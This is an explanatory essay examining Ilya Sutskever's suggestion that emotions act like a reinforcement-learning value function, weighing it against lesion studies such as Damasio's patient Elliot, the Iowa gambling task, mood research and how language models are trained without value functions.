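# Ilya Sutskever's claim that emotions work like a value function

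## What Sutskever said about emotions, and what a value function is

Ilya Sutskever is a machine-learning researcher who helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of deep learning. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on 25 November 2025, Sutskever suggested that human emotions do something like the job of a "value function". This is the part of some learning systems that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known.

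Sutskever uses comparisons like this one to find research ideas. When Patel asked him where his ideas come from, he said that he thinks about "how people are, but thinking correctly". To him, thinking correctly means identifying which human features are fundamental. He doubts that the brain's folds matter, but thinks its huge number of neurons probably does. Emotions came up in the conversation as another human feature that might be fundamental.

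### Rewards, values and prediction errors

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes, and so it fixes what the learner comes to pursue. For chess the rule might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A value function is an estimate, partway through a task, of how much reward is still to come. If s is the present situation and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards that follow it, then

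V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E is the average over the ways things might go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The estimate also depends on how the agent acts. Broekens and Baarslag (2014) point out in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, a simulation study of gambling, that an agent that always moves at random should learn different values from one that chooses well.

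Nobody hands the learner V. It starts from an arbitrary guess and corrects the guess as it goes. Suppose the learner passes from situation s to situation s′ and collects a reward r on the way. The prediction error is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is positive if things turned out better than the old estimate implied and negative if they turned out worse. The learner then moves V(s) a small fraction of the way in the direction of the error.

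Sutskever's own example was chess, where a player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a player's estimated chance of winning is 0.60 and drops to 0.25 when she blunders away a knight. The game is still going, so r is 0. With γ set to 1, the error is 0 + 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35, and it is available immediately. If the learner corrects by a tenth of each error, the estimate for the position before the blunder falls from 0.60 to 0.565. The next time a move leads to that position, the error is calculated from the lower estimate, so the estimate for the position before that move ends up slightly lower than it otherwise would. Over many games, these corrections reach the earlier decisions that led to the loss of the knight.

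In what Sutskever described as the naive method, the system takes thousands of steps, or hundreds of thousands, to produce a solution. The solution's grade then becomes the training signal for every step in the trajectory, the whole sequence from the start of the task to its end. If one blunder loses a forty-move chess game, the thirty-nine decent moves get the same grade as the blunder, and the system needs a great many games to tell them apart. Sutskever's second example was an approach to a mathematics or programming problem that looks hopeless after a thousand steps. With a value function, the learner can penalise the decision to try that approach without waiting for a finished answer. He called the penalty a "reward signal", though strictly it is a prediction error, since the reward function has not yet given any reward. The slip is harmless in a chess lesson but less so in a discussion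 of emotion, where it's unclear from the outset whether one is talking about a reward signal or a prediction error.

### How the claim came up

Patel was the first to mention value functions. He had asked what in human life corresponds to pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Sutskever thought evolution might supply something that pre-training doesn't, and recalled reading about a brain-damaged man who lost his emotions and became very bad at making decisions. The case made him wonder about the role of "our built-in emotions in making us a viable agent". Patel asked what the missing ingredient was and suggested "some almost value function-like thing" that indicates what the end reward of a decision should be. He then asked whether pre-training didn't provide that implicitly. Sutskever said it could, but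 that this was "not 100% obvious".

Patel then asked for the machine-learning analogy for emotions. "It should be some kind of a value function thing," Sutskever replied, but he didn't think there was a great analogy, because value functions don't play a prominent part in what people currently do. He defined the term, using the chess example, and said he expected value functions to become useful in AI despite the present difficulties. He then returned to the patient, saying the case might suggest that emotions modulate the human value function "in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution", and that people might need this to be effective in the world.

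In this last version, a person already has a value function, and emotions modulate it, meaning that they adjust its output. This claim is much weaker than the slogan "emotions are a value function", which makes the two identical. Sutskever also qualified the claim with two maybes and based it on one medical case that he was recalling from memory.

Sutskever told Patel that a value function makes reinforcement learning more efficient, but that researchers could get the same results without one, "just more slowly". He thought the more fundamental problem was that AI models generalize much worse than people, meaning that they do worse in situations unlike those in their training. His claim about emotions has spread more widely than these qualifications. The Substack newsletter saanyaojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, presents emotions as a compact value function and reports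 that Sutskever considers this the missing ingredient in machine learning, which is close to the opposite of what he told Patel.

### Simple signals in a changed world

Patel also remarked that emotions are impressively useful for something so easy to understand. Sutskever agreed that they are simple compared with what people learn, perhaps simple enough to map out in a form humans could follow. He thought this simplicity explained their usefulness, because a simple mechanism is useful across a very broad range of situations, while a complex one can be very useful where it fits. Human emotions come mostly from mammal ancestors, with a little fine-tuning later and some social emotions that other mammals may lack. He argued that because emotions aren't sophisticated, they still serve people well in a world quite unlike the one they evolved in.

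He offered hunger as a counterexample, since it guides people badly now that food is abundant, though he wasn't sure that hunger counts as an emotion. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, says that it doesn't. On this account, hunger and pain are hardwired signals with a fixed meaning and are part of the reward, while emotions are reactions to a change in one's situation. If that's right, hunger misleads people in rich countries because an old reward function is operating in a new environment. They may still predict accurately how satisfying the next meal will be, in which case a better value function wouldn't help.

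A fair objection to the claim that emotions are simple is that they only look simple to people who haven't thought about them much, and that the line between feeling and thought is hard to draw anyway. A hunch that an argument is wrong, for example, could be called either. Guilt supports this objection. By Broekens's own analysis, to feel it fully a person must recognise that other people exist, imagine being in their position, see that she caused the harm, and judge how bad the harm was. Sutskever can reply that the unpleasant signal is simple and the machinery that sets it off is not. His wording leaves room for this, because he called emotions simple only relative to what people learn. But if guilt consists mostly of recognising the situation, then a list of a few basic emotions would leave out most of what makes guilt useful.

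Much later in the interview, Sutskever gave emotions another role. He called humans "semi-RL agents" (RL is reinforcement learning) who chase a reward until "the emotions or whatever" make them tire of it, and then chase a different one. This doesn't fit the value-function reading, because a value function predicts reward and can't make the learner want something else. Sutskever is describing a reward function that changes as the learner consumes the reward. Modellers have found such changes useful. In *The pursuit of happiness*, a simulation study of habituation and comparison, agents learned faster in a wide variety of environments when they judged rewards against their prior expectations, but how good a situation seemed to them then differed from how good it was.

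### Value or reward?

The most direct difficulty with the analogy is where each function comes from. In the standard setup, the designer supplies the reward function and the learner works out the value function from experience. Sutskever says evolution hard-coded the emotional part, but an inborn signal of good and bad looks more like a reward, because it is present before the learner has had any experience. Patel also had trouble with this distinction. About an hour after proposing "value function-like", he was describing how ancient drives still steer modern behaviour and admitted that he didn't know which of the two terms was more accurate.

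Changing a learner's reward function changes what it ends up pursuing. But if Sutskever is right that a learner can do without a value function, changing that function during training will mostly make the learner take longer to learn the same behavior. So if emotions are rewards, we should expect a person without them to have different aims, or none, whereas if they are value estimates, we should expect the person to have the same aims but be worse at judging how to achieve them.

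An inborn signal can still be value-like. Engineers sometimes give a learner a rough draft of the value function, written Φ, by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Along any trajectory these additions cancel except at the two ends, so the draft can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Fear of heights might work this way. It would steer a child away from the edge before she has ever fallen, and experience could later refine it. Sutskever's phrase "modulated by emotions" could describe this, or it could equally mean that emotions are plain rewards that the value function learns to predict, and he didn't say which he meant.

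Some evidence suggests that feelings act as rewards. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between options that paid or cost them money, and asked them at intervals how pleasant they felt. Across three tasks, people favoured the options that had made them feel better, even after accounting for how much the options had paid. If feelings were only an estimate of future money, they shouldn't have that additional effect. But the feelings were self-reported, and a person's rating may just reflect how much the money is worth to her more accurately than the dollar amount does.

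A value function also returns a single number, and emotions seem to carry more than that. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear tends to make you back away and anger tends to make you advance, and either can draw your attention to something you had missed. Broekens and Baarslag, who are sympathetic to the comparison, first matched hope and fear to V(s), then noticed that a person can feel both at once. A gamble with even odds of winning or losing 1 has a value of 0, the same as an afternoon in which nothing happens. So they split the estimate into a hopeful part of +0.5 from the possible win and a fearful part of −0.5 from the possible loss. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026) goes further and replaces the single score with a vector that has an entry for each of an agent's needs. This objection applies more to the slogan than to Sutskever's own phrase,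 since many different emotions can adjust a single estimate.

### Which quantity is the emotion?

Psychologists and computer scientists had been building such theories for years before the interview, and they disagree about which quantity to pick. In *The computational varieties of emotion*, Eldar (2022) called earlier efforts "mutually inconsistent and limited in scope". The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, whose theory is closest to the reward end, defines emotions in *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* as states that rewards and punishers elicit. Relief, for instance, is what you feel when a punisher stops or fails to arrive.

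Broekens identifies all emotions with the prediction error. Joy registers a change for the better, and distress a change for the worse. Broekens and Baarslag had already argued for this by pointing out that joy fades when the same good thing keeps happening. The reward for the tenth identical present is as large as for the first, so joy can't be the reward. The prediction error, however, shrinks as the learner comes to expect the present. By 2018 Broekens had come to treat fear as a prediction error too, one that someone simulates in advance. The example is a family at the edge of a ravine, where a six-year-old looks down happily while his mother grips him in fright, because she can imagine the fall and he doesn't.

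Value and prediction error are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. A chess player whose chance of winning has stayed at 0.90 for the last ten moves has twice the value of one whose chance has just risen from 0.20 to 0.45. But the first player's prediction error is zero, while the second's is +0.25. The first player should feel better if emotion is value, and the second should if it is prediction error.

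The data on mood, at least, fit the second player somewhat better. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reviews a gambling experiment, repeated by smartphone with 18,420 participants, in which happiness tracked whether things were going better than expected, not total earnings. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, a study of depression and anxiety, found that in laboratory, online and clinical groups, prediction errors affected people's momentary mood more than the expected values of their gambles did. But prediction errors aren't the only influence. In one of the experiments by Parr and colleagues, 101 people chose between two pictures and then saw the reward for each. A combination of the reward they received, the surprise, and the comparison with the picture they had turned down best explained their feelings.

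*Emotions as computations* (Emanuel and Eldar, 2023) assigns different emotions to different computations instead of tying them all to a single quantity. In this account, pleasure and pain evaluate outcomes, while happiness and sadness help a person learn to predict outcomes. Frustration and contentment concern one's own actions, and anger and gratitude concern other people's. Desire, hope, fear and anxiety are part of planning under uncertainty. If this is roughly right, the question "what is the machine-learning analogy for emotions?" has no single answer, and "some kind of a value function thing" describes only some of these emotions.

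The research closest to Sutskever's verb, "modulate", is about mood. Eldar and colleagues propose that mood reflects recent surprises and affects how large the next reward seems. Their example is an animal foraging in spring. If tree after tree has more fruit than expected, the animal's good mood makes each new find seem larger, so it raises its expectations for the whole orchard faster than if it treated each tree separately. *Navigating Uncertainty*, a paper on mood and confidence in decision-making, presents an earlier equation for this effect by Eldar and the neuroscientist Yael Niv. The reward a person perceives is the real reward times bᵐ, where m is mood on a scale from −1 to 1 and b is the strength of the bias. If b is 2, a one-dollar win feels like $1.41 in a fairly good mood (m = 0.5) and like 71 cents in an equally bad one. The learner then updates its values using the perceived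 reward.

Eldar and Niv tested the idea with slot machines. Participants played one set of machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, the winners later preferred the second set, which they had played in a good mood, and the losers preferred the first. The $7 was unrelated to either set of machines, but it changed what these people learned about them. The experiment doesn't show whether evolution hard-coded the effect, or whether brief emotions such as fear or anger work the way a lingering mood does. Eldar and colleagues list the relation between moods and emotions as an unanswered question.

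## The brain-damaged patient who could not decide

Sutskever briefly described a man who had lost his emotional processing to "a stroke or an accident" and no longer felt sad or angry or became animated. The man was still articulate, could solve little puzzles and seemed fine on tests. But he took hours to decide which socks to wear, and he made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever did not name the patient or say where he had read about him.

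The closest published case is a man the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Paul Eslinger and Damasio first described him in 1985 as patient EVR. We can only infer that Sutskever meant Elliot, and Sutskever's account doesn't match Damasio's everywhere.

### Elliot

Elliot was a husband and father with a good job at a business firm when he began to have severe headaches. A benign tumour the size of a small orange was pressing on both frontal lobes from below, and surgeons removed it together with the frontal tissue it had damaged. The damage was greatest in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Damage there can impair decisions without lowering intelligence test scores.

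Elliot's IQ was in the superior range, and he easily passed a test that many patients with frontal damage fail, which involves sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested whether Elliot still knew how people behave. Saver asked him, for example, how someone who has broken a spouse's flowerpot might keep the spouse from getting angry, and what might happen after a bank teller hands over too much money. Elliot did as well as healthy people or better. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

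At work, he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance, or he might stop sorting and read one of them all day. His employer fired him, and so did later employers. He put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, despite his friends' warnings, and went bankrupt. He divorced, married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again. This part of his history fits Sutskever's version well.

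The socks are harder to trace, because Damasio's chapter on Elliot doesn't mention them, though the 1985 report describes him taking hours to choose a restaurant. The most memorable indecision in *Descartes' Error* is that of another, unnamed patient with ventromedial damage. Offered two dates for his next appointment, he spent nearly half an hour going through his other engagements, the likely weather and anything else that might matter. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left.

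Retellings differ on which small choice the patients struggled with. *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio* (Monbiot, 1996), written after a lecture by Damasio, describes patients who spent hours deciding which of two doors to enter. *Caring Machines*, an Edge essay on whether thinking machines are dangerous, attributes the trouble with appointments to Elliot himself and adds trouble choosing lunch and the colour of a pen. *Thinking Faster* (Johnson, 2004), a magazine profile of Damasio, describes patients whose "emotional centers" had suffered strokes, accidents or tumours. That is close to Sutskever's wording, but the profile doesn't mention socks. Sutskever may have read a version that did, or he may have merged several patients in memory.

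### Was the emotion gone?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), raises two doubts about the story: whether the man had lost all emotion or only much of it, and whether the damage had spared the parts of the brain that people use for thinking.

Damasio answers the first question, at least for Elliot, by describing his emotion as "reduced." Elliot rarely got angry, and when he did, the anger flared up and passed quickly. He talked about the collapse of his life as if he had watched it happen to someone else. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, he told the researchers that such subjects had once stirred strong feelings in him but no longer did. Damasio found both flat emotion and poor decisions in all twelve patients he had studied with this type of damage. He told Johnson that shame and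 embarrassment were especially impaired.

Other emotions may be stronger than normal in such patients. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. A player who felt nothing should accept any offer above zero. But *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a review article, reports that patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people. The same patients are more willing to say that one should push a man in front of a trolley to save others, as weak emotion would predict. The review concludes that altered emotional responsiveness can't easily explain both results, though it notes that the trolley answers had no consequences and the ultimatum game involved real money.

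Sutskever later spoke of the man's "emotional center", but it is doubtful that the brain has one. Damasio links the combination of flat emotion and bad decisions to damage in any of three places: the ventromedial cortex, the areas on the right side that register the state of the body, and the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Feelings can survive even extensive damage, as they did in Patient B, another man Damasio studied. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reproduces an interview with a patient of Damasio's who is probably the same man. Herpes encephalitis had destroyed his insula on both sides. The insula is a fold of cortex that monitors the body, and one theory held that a person without it would have no feeling self. When the interviewer asked what he would say if told that he wasn't there, he answered, "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf." *Preserved emotional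 awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who still found pain emotionally unpleasant despite damage to the insula, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate, another region associated with emotion. Elliot's flatness was still real, but these cases mean that "no emotion" is a poor description of what a lesion in one place does.

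### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explains these patients with the somatic marker hypothesis, the proposal that bodily feelings tied to past outcomes steer choices. Suppose a woman once lost money to a charming business partner and felt sick about it. According to the hypothesis, her ventromedial cortex stores a link between that type of situation and that bodily state. Years later, another charming man offers her a deal. As she imagines accepting it, the link activates and her stomach tightens. Sometimes the brain skips the stomach and simulates the signals it would have sent, which Damasio calls the "as-if body loop". He told Johnson that this can take a tenth of a second, while the route through the body may take more than a second. Either way, the feeling marks the deal as bad, whether or not she notices it. She then rejects the deal or examines it more carefully, and has fewer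 options left to reason about.

Damasio claims that feelings narrow the options so that reasoning can finish in time, not that they make the decision. He suspected that without them, Elliot's cold-blooded reasoning "prevented him from assigning different values to different options". The patient with the appointment book also lacked the embarrassment that would have made him realize he was wasting everyone's time.

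A somatic marker is very close to a value function, since it is a learned prediction of good or bad that arrives before the outcome does. Damasio compares it to what bumblebees learn. Bees are born liking nectar, but they have to learn which colour of flower is likely to contain it, and as few as three visits may be enough. In reinforcement learning terms, nectar is the reward and a learned preference for yellow flowers, say, is the value, so evolution provided only the reward. If human markers work the same way, evolution supplies the feelings and experience attaches them to particular options. That supports Sutskever's comparison with a value function, but it counts somewhat against his suggestion that evolution hard-coded the important part.

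Markers can also mislead. The patient with the appointment book had driven to the laboratory the day before on icy roads. A woman ahead of him skidded on a patch of ice, braked in panic and went into a ditch, and he then drove calmly across the same patch. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar advantage in a betting task. People learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on it. Healthy people's previous bets swayed their next ones, while people with damage to this part of the brain bet more rationally.

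### Four decks of cards

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues published a card game that finally showed in the laboratory what was wrong with patients like Elliot. The player starts with a loan of play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from deck A or B wins $100, and every card from C or D wins $50. Some cards also carry a loss, and these losses total $1,250 for every ten cards in A or B and $250 for every ten in C or D. Ten cards from A or B, the bad decks, therefore cost the player $250 overall, and ten from C or D, the good decks, earn $250. A learner that estimated values correctly would value a card at −$25 in A and B and +$25 in C and D.

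Healthy players tried all four decks, favoured the high-paying A and B at first and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage tried C and D too, but kept going back to A and B. Six of these patients repeated the task over the following months and didn't improve.

Bechara's team also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. Patients and healthy players both reacted after they won or lost money. As the game went on, healthy players also began to react before drawing a card, most strongly before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients never did. In 1997 the team reported that healthy players were having these warning reactions and favoring the better decks before they could explain which decks were better.

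These patients are the best evidence for Sutskever's comparison. They responded to rewards and punishments when these arrived, but didn't seem to predict them. A learner with a working reward function and a broken value function should behave the same way. But the warning reaction can't be enough for good play, because some healthy people who call themselves risk-takers had it and still preferred the bad decks.

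### Other ways to lose at cards

Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 and questioned the players in more detail. Those who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, so their sweating may have resulted from this knowledge rather than produced it. Barnaby Dunn and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and considered the somatic marker hypothesis elegant but in need of more evidence. Neither their criticism nor Maia and McClelland's explains why the patients lose.

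The order of the cards explains that better. Fellows (2010), in *Damaged Self, Damaged Control*, points out that the big losses in the bad decks turn up only after several draws, by which time everyone has come to prefer those decks. To do well, a player has to abandon that first impression. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and nine patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. The patients could learn what a deck was worth but had trouble unlearning it, a problem that researchers had seen in monkeys with similar damage as far back as the 1960s. Elliot's success at card sorting doesn't contradict this, because that task required him to give up a rule rather than a preference, as the gambling game did.

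Fellows and a colleague later narrowed the problem down further with a task in which people learned by trial and error which of two Japanese characters was more often correct. The feedback was sometimes misleading. Patients with ventromedial damage learned normally from being right but very little from being wrong. As an invented example from the gambling game, suppose a player has come to expect $100 a card from deck A, and the next card wins $100 but carries a loss of $1,250. The prediction error is −1,150 − 100 = −$1,250. A player who corrects by a tenth of the error now expects −$25 and should leave the deck. One who corrects by only a hundredth when a result is worse than expected still expects $87.50 and will probably stay. Elliot's loyalty to his business partner looks a lot like this failure to learn from bad results.

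Damasio considered and rejected the idea that his patients were insensitive to punishment. They avoided a deck immediately after a loss, then gradually returned to it. He also reports that Elliot and the others played almost normally when the game was reversed so that penalties came first and rewards later. But *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review, describes a reversed version in which patients kept choosing the bad decks. These conflicting results make it hard to be confident about which part of learning has failed.

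Fellows describes a rat experiment that is even harder to reconcile with the view that a lack of emotion is the trouble. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the ventromedial region, made rats slow to change their choices when the rewarded option changed. Damaging the amygdala as well removed the problem. If too little emotional signal had caused the problem, the second injury should have made it worse.

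So the second question from the Effective Altruism Forum has no clear answer. Elliot had also lost the white matter in the core of his right frontal lobe, and Damasio wondered whether he had a subtle defect in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Fellows says it's still unclear whether the learning problem causes these patients' troubles in daily life or merely comes from damage to the same area. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, stressed in his comments on the interview how much had remained fine in Sutskever's patient. Elliot's test scores support this, but on most of the tests he only had to list options or predict consequences, not choose.

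### Choosing between things you like equally

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) is the closest thing to a laboratory test of the patient's trouble choosing socks. In the study, 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people chose from pairs of artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The researchers picked items as close in value as possible and showed many of the pairs 15 times.

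The patients were no slower than healthy people, as they should have been if such damage leaves people stuck whenever the options are about equally good. When they chose the item they usually ranked higher, they took 1.9 seconds on average, against 2.3 for healthy people, a difference that could be chance. When they went against their usual ranking, they were clearly faster, at 4.8 seconds against 6.4. But they changed their minds more often from one repetition to the next. Yu and colleagues tested each patient in each category, 39 tests in all, and every time the choices were consistent with a coherent ranking that wavered. Earlier studies, including one by Fellows, had found such patients choosing in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A, which could mean that they have no stable values to consult. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review of lesion studies,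 also describes the effects on consistency as small and says that these patients "can still make decisions readily".

This doesn't refute the stories about restaurants and appointments. Elliot got lost in tasks that set no limit on what he could consider. Someone choosing an appointment date can consider the weather, the traffic and next month's plans, whereas a choice between two chocolate bars ends with the press of a button. But hours of indecision don't seem to be the usual result of the damage, and the estimates these patients use seem to be noisy rather than absent.

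### How much of this concerns a value function?

Elliot mostly looks like someone who kept his rewards but lost the ability to estimate value well. After his operation he still wanted to run businesses and be married, but he was terrible at both. He had also stopped enjoying or dreading things that used to move him, which looks more like a loss of reward. Damage from a tumour is unlikely to match the distinction between reward and value in machine learning.

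Fellows and Farah also tested γ, the discount on distant rewards in the formula for value. They asked people to choose between a hypothetical sum of money now and a larger sum after 7 to 186 days. Patients with ventromedial damage were no more impatient than the other participants, so a lower γ probably doesn't explain bad financial decisions like Elliot's. However, when asked to list events in their own futures, they didn't look as far ahead as people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

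*Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* is the lesion research that comes closest to what Sutskever actually said. It reports that damage to the middle of the frontal lobes could make people either more or less responsive to reward, perhaps depending on the exact location. It suggests that the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, may calculate expected rewards, and that the ventromedial cortex may then "modulate or contextualise" them. This matches Sutskever's more careful version, except that a region of cortex does the adjusting, and the proposal doesn't require the adjustment to be an emotion.

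Elliot's case lends some support to Sutskever's doubts about pre-training, because Elliot knew the options, the likely consequences and the social rules, and still couldn't choose well. *Caring Machines* goes much further and argues that a machine without feelings would lie inert like a severely depressed person, since to decide is to want. That doesn't follow, because a chess program picks its moves by comparing numbers, without needing feelings. Elliot's case shows that a person needs a usable ranking of the options as well as knowledge, but it doesn't show what has to supply that ranking.

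Elliot's case is weakest as evidence on whether evolution hard-coded the missing part. He was an adult when the tumour appeared, so he could have lost something inborn, something he had learned, or the connection between them. People with damage from birth would be more informative. Damasio describes one, whom S. S. Ackerly and A. L. Benton reported in 1948. He was not stupid, but he never held a job, was neither happy nor sad, and hardly changed his behaviour in response to reward or punishment. But surgeons who explored his brain when he was nineteen found that the left frontal lobe was little more than a cavity and the right one was missing, so he had lost a great deal besides emotion.

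## The teenage driver, and why people learn from less than AI models do

Sutskever's other main example is a teenager learning to drive, who still has what the patient had lost. Patel asked how a new driver can correct her own mistakes without the kind of checkable score that AI models train on. Sutskever answered that "they have their value function". In his account, a teenager can tell from the first minutes at the wheel how badly she is driving and how unsure of herself she is. She learns from that, and after 10 hours, he said, "you're good to go."

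Sutskever credited the ten-hour figure to Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, but it is probably too low. In Britain, the agency that runs the driving test has put the average for people who pass at about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. That is still very little by the standards of machine learning, so the comparison still holds. The claim that the teenager has no teacher is harder to defend, because a learner usually has an instructor or a parent in the next seat telling her to slow down. Still, she makes far more small corrections than anyone comments on.

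Sutskever called this inner sense extremely robust, apart from a few exceptions around addiction. Many drivers overrate their general skill, but they can still notice immediately when the car is drifting towards the kerb. When the psychologist Ola Svenson asked students in 1981 to compare themselves with the rest of their group, 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes rated themselves more skilful than the median driver. If all of a driver's value estimates are too high by the same amount, the excess cancels when she compares one moment with the next, and the prediction error is still correct.

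It's also unclear where her value function comes from. A learner's value estimates usually start as arbitrary guesses, but the teenager's are useful before she has driven a mile, so she can't have learned them from driving. Evolution may have supplied some, such as alarm at anything that approaches fast. She must have carried others over from cycling, crossing roads and years in the passenger seat. Applying that experience to driving is itself generalization. Her value function therefore can't explain why she generalizes well, because she must already generalize well for it to be useful in her first hour of driving.

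### Evolution or better learning?

Sutskever considered a rival explanation, that people can learn from little data because evolution has already given them much of what they need. He finds this plausible for vision, hearing and movement. A robot can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, but it seemed to him far out of reach to teach one a new skill in the real world as fast as a person learns it. He remembered being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of his time at home and sees little variety.

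Mathematics and programming are different because they are recent, and our distant ancestors didn't need them. Sutskever argued that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, the reason is probably not inherited knowledge, and people may have "just better machine learning, period". He first included language too, but then focused on mathematics and coding, which was sensible because people have been talking for much longer than they have been programming.

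By this argument, driving is a poor example because it consists mostly of vision and movement. The case that people have better learning machinery than models has to rest on skills like mathematics and programming. That case is incomplete, because a new skill can draw on old abilities, such as judging quantities or remembering where things are. People also designed algebraic notation and programming languages for human minds and dropped versions that people found too hard to follow, so we would expect people to find them fairly learnable.

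The difference in data is real, but its size depends on what one counts. By the age of 13, a child has encountered perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a ratio of roughly 100,000 to 1. But children also see, hear and handle things, and LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the interview, thinks people have both a very strong general way of learning and specialized inherited knowledge in some important areas. He also replied that people are not as robust as Sutskever thinks and don't generalize all that well.

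Sutskever's own example of good generalization was a pair of students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that AI models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations. He said the second student has the "it" factor, and remembered someone like that from his undergraduate days.

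The comparison between the students helps explain why a model can do very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. It is weak evidence about the effects of practice, though, because anyone who excels after 100 hours is probably more talented and would likely have the better career even after another 9,900. Sutskever also offered a more mundane explanation. Companies choose which tasks to train their models on, and he suspects that they inadvertently take inspiration from the tests whose results they want to publish. If so, some of the gap between test results and practical work comes from what people teach the models rather than how the models learn.

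Sutskever said one possible obstacle to closing the gap is that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. The caveat is notable because he had earlier argued from the opposite assumption. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* recalls a 2024 talk in which he treated an artificial neuron as equivalent to a biological one, and argued that a ten-layer network should therefore be able to do anything a brain can do in a tenth of a second. The post calls this "extraordinarily dubious". In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London had found that they needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. If real neurons are like that, people may need less data partly because they do more computing on each piece of it, and a machine that learned the same way could be very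 expensive to run.

Even so, Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a better method exists. He has opinions about the underlying principle but said that circumstances made it hard to discuss. The Forum post speculates that his company has no great ideas that its rivals lack, and that secrecy conveniently hides this.

### How language models learn without a value function

Companies have trained language models to reason without the mid-task estimates that the teenager seems to have. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, a checker gives each final answer 1 or 0, and the training program compares each attempt with the group. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt then gets

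(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

and each wrong one gets

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training makes every step in a correct attempt more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and every step in a wrong attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The group average is itself a crude value estimate, about a 25% chance of success before the model starts this problem, but the method has no estimate for any later point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a value function put the chance of success at 0.25 at the start, 0.60 after a clever substitution and 0.10 after a mistake in the algebra, and that the final answer was wrong. With γ set to 1, the prediction errors are +0.35, −0.50 and −0.10. Their sum is −0.25, the same as the attempt's score minus the group average, but the value function credits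 the substitution and puts most of the blame on the algebra mistake.

Over many attempts, training with group scoring will favour the clever substitution, because it will turn up more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones. This is why Sutskever concedes that researchers could manage without a value function, "just more slowly".

The Chinese company DeepSeek used group scoring for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. One reason was to save computation, because a separate value model is usually about as large as the model it judges. Patel recalled another reason from DeepSeek's paper, which is that there are so many possible paths that it may be hard to learn how promising a half-finished one is. He added that in programming, a model often has a wrong idea, then goes back and changes something. An attempt that looks hopeless partway through may therefore soon be corrected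 and succeed.

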